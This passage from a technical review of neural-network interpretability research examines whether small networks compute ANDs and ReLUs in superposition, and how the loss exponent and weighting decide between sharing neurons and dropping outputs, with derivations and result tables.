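Adler and colleagues report that the network seems to have no "plan B" once codes no longer fit. They also tracked the weights during training and saw the codes form gradually from the random starting values. Kong and colleagues report that the appearance of these codes correlates closely with improving accuracy. This is consistent with the network relying on the codes to compute its answers, but almost anything that improves during training would also correlate with accuracy. A stronger test would be to disable the coding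 neurons of one clause and check whether the errors fall mainly on examples where only that clause is true.

The scaling experiment also limits what we can conclude about superposition from the codes. If errors begin once there are as many clauses as neurons, the accurate networks compute no more ANDs than they have neurons. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in this experiment don't really reach superposition. Training found the shared code of the 2024 construction, but without the saving in neurons that motivated that construction.

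### Could clauses outnumber neurons?

Adler and colleagues still maintain that features can outnumber neurons, and they say that many more clauses fit when each has two inputs instead of four. Their packing estimate supports a smaller increase. A coding neuron for a two-input clause uses two positive weights instead of four, so the 16 in the formula becomes 8 and the number of clauses doubles. With 32 inputs and two coding neurons per clause, 32 neurons would have room for 64 clauses.

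The adjusted formula gives four coding neurons per clause for the first network, which had 16 inputs, 16 neurons and 8 clauses, but the clause x3 ∧ x11 had six. The network had spare capacity, so it doesn't show where two-input codes would run out.

The formula also implies that the maximum number of clauses per neuron depends on the number of inputs, m. If two coding neurons per clause are enough and each clause has four inputs, the maximum is m/32. This equals one at m = 32, the only value in the scaling experiment. With 128 inputs, four clauses per neuron should fit.

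The scaling experiment therefore can't distinguish a packing limit from a simpler rule that each clause needs about one neuron. The two explanations predict the same breaking point for 32 inputs but different ones for 128, so an obvious next step would be to repeat the experiment with more inputs.

If the number of inputs grows with the number of neurons, d, the packing estimate grows like d² divided by the number of neurons per code. This resembles the upper limit of order d²/log d features for d neurons in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Constant factors matter a lot at small sizes. For d = m = 32 and codes of two neurons, the packing estimate gives 32 clauses, which is just where superposition would begin.

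Sparsity may be an equally serious obstacle. For a four-input clause to be true, at least four of the 32 inputs must be on, or one in eight, compared with three in a hundred in Newgas's default setting. A neuron with weight 1 from 16 of the inputs, weight 0 from the rest and a bias of −3 fires when at least four of its 16 inputs are on. It fires 5% of the time when four random inputs are on and 66% of the time when eight are on, whether or not they make a clause true.

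Kong and colleagues used data in this less sparse range. In their true examples, between a quarter and three eighths of the inputs are on (8 to 12 when there are 32). They also trained networks with far fewer neurons than the formula had clauses, so their results are a partial test. In the experiment below, every network has eight neurons, preceded by a trainable linear layer that adds no ReLUs. The last column is calculated for a network that recognises up to eight clauses perfectly and drops the rest.

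| Clauses | Inputs | Test accuracy after training | Accuracy with up to eight dedicated neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 86.8% | 100% |
| 8 | 32 | 80.6% | 100% |
| 16 | 64 | 79.2% | 76% |
| 32 | 128 | 76.6% | 65% |

The trained networks do worse than dedicated neurons when there are enough neurons for every clause, and better when there are too few. With 32 clauses, they do better by about 12 percentage points, so they can't be computing only eight of the clauses.

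This is the best numerical support for the idea that trained formula networks use information about more clauses than they have neurons. It is still far from computing 32 ANDs accurately, since the accuracy is 76.6% and guessing would give 50%.

A cruder function than AND might also explain the result. In a true example, at least one clause has all four inputs on. Half the false examples come from turning off one input of such a clause, and the other half are random assignments that satisfy no clause. A network could do better than chance by measuring how strongly the active inputs cluster within clauses, even if it often failed to distinguish three active inputs from four. Measuring accuracy separately on the two kinds of false example would help detect this.

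Accuracy also falls surprisingly little between 8 and 32 clauses, possibly because the packing formula gives the same number of coding neurons per clause at each size. These Boolean formulas always have four times as many inputs as clauses, so the number of coding neurons per clause is always a quarter of the total number of neurons. With eight neurons, that is two per clause in every row of the table. The packing formula would therefore predict roughly constant difficulty rather than a sudden collapse at eight clauses. Interference should still increase, because larger Boolean formulas have more active inputs.

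Adding neurons improved accuracy only gradually. With eight clauses and the same additional linear layer, average accuracy rose from 80.2% with 8 neurons to 87.1% with 16 and 91.6% with 32. Kong and colleagues allowed only 50 passes over the data, and even four neurons per clause didn't produce an accurate network in that time. Because training was so short, these figures reflect how quickly the networks learn as well as how much they can compute.

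### One output may not need separate ANDs

Counting clauses has a more basic problem when the network has a single output. The output only has to indicate whether any clause is true, so the network need not represent the clauses separately. In the extreme case, a formula containing all 496 pairs of 32 inputs is true whenever at least two inputs are on, so one neuron with weight 1 from every input and a bias of −1 computes it. Counting clauses would wrongly credit this neuron with computing 496 ANDs in superposition.

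Formulas with fewer and less regular clauses don't simplify as much, but they may still allow partial shortcuts. The matching columns are evidence that the networks of Adler and colleagues did represent individual clauses, but the number of clauses alone doesn't show how many nonlinear functions a network had to compute.

Adler and colleagues also trained networks with more than one output. One network, with 32 neurons, two outputs and 16 clauses in total, reached a test accuracy of 97.30%. Each neuron in this network has two readout weights, one for each output, so it can raise one output and lower the other. The network also has to distinguish the two sets of clauses.

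Adding outputs didn't remove the limit. With three outputs and 24 clauses, test accuracy was 95.05%, and with four outputs and 32 clauses, the error rose to about one third. Adler and colleagues found that the total number of clauses again had to stay within the number of neurons. (The size of the last error depends on how they count partly correct answers. If all four outputs must be right and errors are independent, an error of one third means that each output is wrong only about 10% of the time.)

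The two-output network only partly addresses the objection. Although it must distinguish clauses that belong to different outputs, it can still merge clauses within the same output. It also has 32 neurons for 16 clauses, twice as many as a dedicated solution needs.

A conclusive experiment would give each chosen AND its own output and use far fewer ANDs than there are pairs of inputs. For example, with 128 inputs, 32 neurons and 64 ANDs that share no inputs, each output would require a separate nonlinear function, and there would be twice as many outputs as neurons. Each input would have exactly one partner, so the matching columns of the 2024 construction would be easy to detect. Networks trained on this task could still drop half the outputs, and then how heavily the loss penalizes a few large errors would matter as much as the room for codes.

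## How the loss function decides between shared neurons and dropped outputs

A network with too few neurons can make a small error on every output, or it can compute some outputs perfectly and drop the rest. Which option gives the lower loss depends on how the loss function combines the errors. Elementary linear algebra shows that plain squared error can be the same for both.

### A tie under squared error

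Suppose exactly two of the m inputs are on. There are N = m(m − 1)/2 such input vectors, and each makes exactly one AND true. The targets form the N × N identity matrix if we give each output a row and the input vector that makes it true the matching column.

The neuron activations form a second table, Y, with d rows and N columns. If the readout has no constants, the outputs are RY, a matrix of rank at most d. As long as the rows of Y are linearly independent, the readout with the lowest squared error makes RY a projection matrix P. The diagonal entries of P add up to d, and so do the squares of all its entries. The total squared error is therefore

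N − 2d + d = N − d

The first layer doesn't appear in this formula, so dedicated neurons, random weights and a carefully shared circuit all give the same error, provided their activations are linearly independent. Adding a constant to the readout acts like adding one neuron and lowers the error by at most 1.

With m = 100 and d = 1,000, all of these solutions have an error of 3,950, but their outputs differ. Dedicated neurons compute 1,000 pairs exactly and output 0 for the other 3,950. A layer that shares its neurons evenly outputs about 0.2 for every true pair, while its false outputs have a typical size of only 0.006. A threshold of 0.1 on the shared layer's outputs would identify nearly every true pair, whereas the dedicated neurons miss 80% of them.

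### What breaks the tie

One way to break the tie is to count errors on true outputs w times as much as errors on false ones. Let h be an output's diagonal entry in P, which is the value the least-squares readout gives when that output should be 1. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, call this number the leverage and show that it determines how much interference a linear readout must accept. For an output with leverage h, the lowest possible weighted error works out to

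w(1 − h)/(1 + (w − 1)h)

The leverages always add up to d. For w = 1 the formula is 1 − h, which is linear, so the total loss doesn't depend on how the network distributes the leverages. For w above 1 the curve is convex, and the total loss is lowest when every output has the same leverage. For w below 1 the curve is concave, and dedicated neurons give the lowest total loss.

In the example with 1,000 neurons, dedicated neurons have 2.8 times the error of an evenly shared layer when w = 10. If true and false outputs carry the same total weight, w is 4,949 and the ratio is about 1,000, or slightly under half that if the readout has constants. Newgas gave true pairs a third of the total weight, so his loss strongly favoured sharing even though its exponent was 2.

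Weight decay also favors dense shared neurons, because they can reach the same squared error as dedicated neurons with smaller weights. Newgas attributes the size of his learned weights, around 1/√d, to this penalty.

When three inputs are on, three ANDs are true at once and any two of them share an input, so the targets are correlated. Each of the 100 directions that correspond to sums of the inputs then accounts for about twice as much of the squared total as each of the other directions. The best possible outputs of rank 1,000 leave 78.2% of the error of always outputting 0, compared with 79.8% for 1,000 dedicated neurons. So under plain squared error, no circuit can beat dedicated neurons by more than about 2% at Newgas's default size.

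The exponent in the loss has a much stronger effect. With squared errors, twenty errors of 0.25 add 1.25 to the loss, which is more than the 1 added by dropping an output whose target is 1. With fourth powers, the same twenty errors add only 0.08, and the dropped output still adds 1.

### An apparent success that came from the targets

The clearest experiments on the loss function use the compressed ReLU task, in which a network with 50 neurons must output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Unlike in an AND task, each output depends on only one input, so the network needs its nonlinearity only to remove negative values.

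Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the task in 2025 as a testbed for methods that split a network's weights into components. According to Bhagat and colleagues, a network that computes 50 of the outputs perfectly and ignores the other 50 has a loss of 0.0833 per output, adjusted for how often inputs are on. The trained network attracted attention because it reached about 0.06 and seemed to treat all inputs alike, which looked like computing in superposition.

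The original network had an additional component. It placed the inputs along 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, added the neurons' contribution to this vector, and read the outputs back along the same directions. Since random directions aren't exactly at right angles, each input leaked a little into the outputs of the others. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to training an ordinary one-layer network on the targets

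ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a fixed matrix that mixes the inputs. The neurons had to correct the leakage as well as compute the ReLUs.

The tie under squared error explains how the additional work can lower the loss. With one positive input on at a time, the targets form the matrix I + M. If M is zero, all 100 directions are equally strong, and 50 neurons leave an error of 50 whichever directions they represent. A symmetric random M with entries of typical size 0.03 spreads the strengths from about 0.4 to 1.6. The network can then represent the 50 strongest directions and drop the rest, leaving an error of only about 29. Ignoring M on negative inputs adds about 9. The total error is then about 38, compared with 50 when M is zero. This corresponds to a loss of about 0.063, close to what the trained network achieved.

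The experiments fit this account. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' weights lay mostly in the space spanned by the 50 strongest directions, and that a symmetric random M reproduced the original results almost exactly. With M set to zero, training on sparse inputs never beat the baseline. The loss fell as they increased the scale of M to about 0.03, then rose.

The mixing might still have merely helped training find a good solution that would also work on clean targets. To test this, they trained a network with mixing and then continued training it without it. Its loss immediately returned to the baseline.

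Shi and colleagues point out that each of these curves comes from a single run, and that a hand-built solution derived from M doesn't match the trained loss. The single runs are less of a concern for the central claim, because later work repeated the clean case from ten random starts and got the same result.

### From squares to fourth powers

Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers behind the original task, suggested in an online comment that a loss which penalizes outlying errors more might produce the missing superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this by training on clean targets and replacing the squared error with higher powers of the error.

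Under squared error, the networks learned half the outputs perfectly and ignored the other half, so the coefficient of variation of the errors across outputs was 0.999. With loss exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, the errors were nearly even, with coefficients of 0.028 to 0.046. The coefficient varied by at most 0.003 between random starts.

A small calculation shows why the change happens so close to 2. Suppose the network has 50 neurons and one of 100 inputs is on with value 1, so the targets form a 100 × 100 identity matrix. Dropping half the outputs gives an average loss of 0.5 at any exponent. If the outputs share the neurons evenly, the loss depends on their slope, which is the value an output gives when the right answer is 1. A lower slope reduces the interference on the other 99 outputs but increases the error on the true one. The table assumes normally distributed interference and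 uses the best slope for each exponent.

| Exponent | Cost of dropping half | Cost of sharing evenly | Best slope when sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.013 | 0.76 |

Sharing neurons and dropping outputs give the same loss when the loss exponent is 2. Dropping outputs gives a lower loss at smaller exponents, but sharing neurons quickly gives a much lower loss as the exponent rises above 2. An exponent of 4 is not special, which agrees with Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's findings.

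The tie does not explain why training under squared error always ended with half the outputs dropped. The most likely reason is that several inputs are often on together. Each input had a 2% chance of being on, so about 60% of examples had at least two inputs on. When a positive and a negative input share a neuron, the negative input cancels part of the positive input's signal. Dedicated neurons avoid this, and because the solutions are otherwise tied, even a small advantage is enough to favor dedicated neurons.

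### The price in squared error

The errors may not be as even as they appear, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured each output's error only on examples where its own input was positive. This excludes interference on outputs that should be 0, where a shared network makes most of its errors.

Their appendix contains a number that allows a check. When a single input is on, the output rises with an average slope of 0.81 instead of 1. The outputs for all 100 inputs, each on alone at value 1, form a matrix of rank at most 50 whose diagonal adds up to 81. The squared entries of such a matrix must sum to at least 81²/50, or about 131. The squared error is therefore at least

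100 − 2 × 81 + 131 = 69

compared with 50 for a network that serves half the inputs and drops the rest. The shared network is thus nearly 40% worse by the measure that the earlier experiments used. Almost all of this error is interference: at the minimum, about 66 of the 69 comes from outputs that should be 0, with a typical size of 0.08 each.

This doesn't count against the result, since the network trained on fourth powers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that the half-served baseline is about 28 times worse than the trained network on the fourth-power loss, compared with 37 times in the simple calculation above. Adding a constant to the dropped outputs improves the baseline only slightly, to 26 times worse. The network's slope of 0.81 is also consistent with this loss, for which the best slope is 0.76 if the interference is normally distributed and 0.82 if it has the same size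 on every output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim likewise attribute the reduced slope to interference.

Whether the network "computes all 100 functions" depends on how much error one allows. Its outputs are good enough to tell which inputs are on when few are, and they rank inputs by size fairly well, but they don't accurately reproduce the ReLU.

### The code that the network learned

In the network trained on fourth powers, each input's codeword consists of 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, which is a more even spread than chance would produce.

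The readout nearly inverts the first layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared it with a scaled pseudoinverse (the closest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix) of the first layer's weight matrix W, and found a cosine similarity of 0.996. Replacing the trained readout with this pseudoinverse multiplied the loss by 1.15. A network that used the pseudoinverse throughout training had a loss only 1.05 times the original, so most of the increase from the replacement occurred because the first layer had adapted to a slightly different readout.

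Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a swap test to check that the codewords identify the inputs. They took the activations that one input produced and moved them onto the codeword neurons of another input with a codeword of the same length. The largest output was then always that of the second input, so the exact sizes of the activations do not identify the input. The test is mild, though, because it activates one codeword at a time, and sharing neurons only becomes difficult when codewords are active together.

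Rebuilding the network provides stronger evidence. The rebuilt network kept the list of which neurons belong to which codeword, but only three numbers determined all its weights: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the readout. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. A random network had 56 times the trained network's loss, about twice the loss of the half-served baseline.

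The particular codewords turned out not to matter much. Using the same three-number recipe, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks from artificial codes with five neurons per input:

| Code | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Every neuron in the same number of codewords | 1.67 |
| Random, then adjusted to reduce overlaps | 1.36 |
| Same number of codewords per neuron, adjusted to reduce overlaps | 1.12 |
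| The trained network's own codewords | 1.13 |

Training therefore found a good type of code, though not the only good one. Reducing the overlap between codewords helps because fourth powers are most sensitive to the largest interference. The main thing still unexplained is why the large weights vary. Neurons in more codewords have smaller large weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. However, the fitted weights vary nearly as much when every neuron is in the same number of codewords.

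### How close this is to the sparse construction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say their network appears to be an instance of the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed for ANDs, though they call the match suggestive rather than exact. The first layers are similar. About 11% of the weights in their network's first layer are large and positive, and most of the rest are near zero, much as in a sparse construction with p = 0.11.

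In the sparse construction, however, the neurons that two inputs share compute their AND, so every pair needs some. In the compressed ReLU network, shared neurons only cause interference. Each of its 50 neurons is in about 11 codewords, so two inputs share 0.55 neurons on average, and at least 45% of pairs share none. The sparse construction's readout would have no neurons to read for those pairs. The compressed network's neurons also have no biases, so a single active input is enough to activate them, whereas the sparse construction relies on a bias of −1 to prevent this.

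Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They note that the task has continuous values and a single layer, and that neither the code nor the low loss shows that the theorem's guarantee holds for Boolean inputs. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find sparse codewords when the loss rewards evenly spread errors. It provides less evidence about whether training would find the hand-built circuit for ANDs.

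### A separate group compares both losses

Shi and colleagues note that the original experiment, the critique by Bhagat and colleagues, and the fourth-power result share a senior author. Borobia and colleagues, a separate group, trained networks on the same task under both losses at several sizes, mostly with twice as many inputs as neurons. They also measured untrained random codes for comparison.

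Even the best linear readout of a first layer has some interference, with a theoretical minimum that depends on the layer's size. Under squared error, the interference was 19 to 32 times the minimum, because inputs with tiny weights are almost impossible to read. Under fourth powers, it was within 0.1% of the minimum. Random codes came within 2% without any training, so the fourth-power result does little to show that training found an unusually good code. Interference is close to the minimum whenever the leverages are nearly equal, as they are in random codes.

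A second measure distinguishes the trained codes from the random ones. It measures how many inputs can be on at once before a linear rule with a threshold can no longer reliably detect whether a given input is on. The table gives the result for the worst input in each network, on Boolean inputs and before the ReLU. A value of 4.5 means that such a rule works for up to four active inputs.

| Neurons | Inputs | Squared error | Fourth powers | Untrained random code |
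|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 200 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 400 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 800 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

At every network size, squared error leaves some input unreadable as soon as a second one is on, while fourth-power error produces codes that work with several active inputs. This difference is much larger than the advantage of the fourth-power codes over random ones, which is between one and two active inputs and shrinks as a ratio from 1.42 at 50 neurons to 1.18 at 400. Borobia and colleagues caution that all the networks trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may have been further from convergence.

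They also froze random first layers and trained only the readouts. These readouts had nearly twice as much interference as necessary, but their fourth-power loss was 4.4 to 4.7 times lower than that of the readout with the least interference. When both layers trained together, the network came within about 3% of the least possible interference for its code and reduced the loss even further. So training the first layer matters in this task, even though a random one already spreads its errors evenly.

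These results fit the idea that a higher exponent first makes even leverages preferable to dropped outputs, then favours codes without unusually large overlaps. Random weights would already provide even leverages, but they don't avoid unusually large overlaps.

### Other losses that favour sharing

The network in Gibson's *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026) learned a binary code when trained with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This loss doesn't include a power of the error. The network receives a weighted sum of vectors for a few active items from a large vocabulary, and it must output a probability distribution that gives each active item the same probability and all others zero.

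The learned input weights fall into two groups, so that each item has its own small set of neurons. The readout uses the same sets, with negative weights exactly where the input weights are positive. This is similar to a Bloom filter, which marks several positions for each item in a collection and reports an item as present if all of its positions are marked. A Bloom filter never misses an item, but it occasionally reports an absent one because other items have marked all of its positions. Gibson's network made the same kind of mistake. In its rare failures, an inactive item whose neurons were all covered by those of active items received about as much probability as the active ones.

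The loss favors sharing neurons over dropping outputs. Giving an active item almost no probability can raise the loss by an arbitrarily large amount, so dropping half the vocabulary would raise it greatly. A false positive raises it much less. With ten active items, sharing the probability equally with an inactive eleventh adds only ln(11/10), or about 0.1. This asymmetry resembles extra weight on true outputs more than a higher exponent on the error, since an occasional large error on a false output adds little to the loss. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* only partly explains the trained weights, and its task is to identify active items rather than to compute ANDs.

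Elhage and colleagues (2022) had earlier trained a network to output the absolute value of each sparse input. Shi and colleagues list it with the compressed ReLU networks as evidence that training can find shared computation under particular objectives. They also note that networks trained only to store and reconstruct sparse inputs share dimensions under ordinary squared error. That is compatible with the tie, because the rank argument covers only linear readouts, and those networks apply a ReLU to their outputs, which removes small negative interference.

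### The exponent on the AND task itself

The researchers who devised the sparse construction had faced the choice of loss on the AND task before any of these papers. In an online discussion of their work, they argued for exponents above 2 because such losses come closer to their own standard of a small error on every output. The best loss they had found in practice also gave extra weight to the outputs that should be 1. True ANDs are rare, so without this weight, a network trained with a low exponent can get a good loss by outputting 0 for everything. After adding the weight, they found that lower exponents might be better for training.

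They also described a preliminary experiment with 100 inputs and 100 neurons. Nearly all errors were below 1/4, the error that a formula without ReLUs achieves. A frozen random first layer with a trained readout did about as well. They considered this weak evidence because they had no clear standard for how small the errors should be, and they were still adjusting the loss and the length of training.

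That informal account appears to be the closest anyone has come to varying the loss exponent on the universal AND task. As of October 2026, no published study seems to compare exponents on this task and examine the resulting weights. Newgas used the root of the weighted mean squared error throughout, and taking the root doesn't change which outputs minimise the error.

The following losses are rough estimates of what such a study might find at his default size (m = 100, d = 1,000, s = 3) with plain fourth powers and no reweighting. Always outputting 0 gives a loss of 3 per input vector, one for each true pair. A thousand dedicated neurons reduce this to 2.4, and the best scaled sum of the two inputs, now with a factor of 0.18 instead of 0.4, reduces it to 0.8. A shared circuit with a well-chosen p and a reduced slope gives about 0.17. The higher exponent should therefore favour computing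 the ANDs even without extra weight on the true ones, although networks with fewer neurons or more active inputs would gain less.

In the same estimate, the unweighted losses of the dense circuit and the sparse construction are within about 10% of each other, because pairs with neither input on dominate this loss and the sparse construction does relatively well on them. The dense circuit may therefore have appeared in his experiments partly because of how the loss was weighted. Training on the AND task with both weightings and several exponents would test this.
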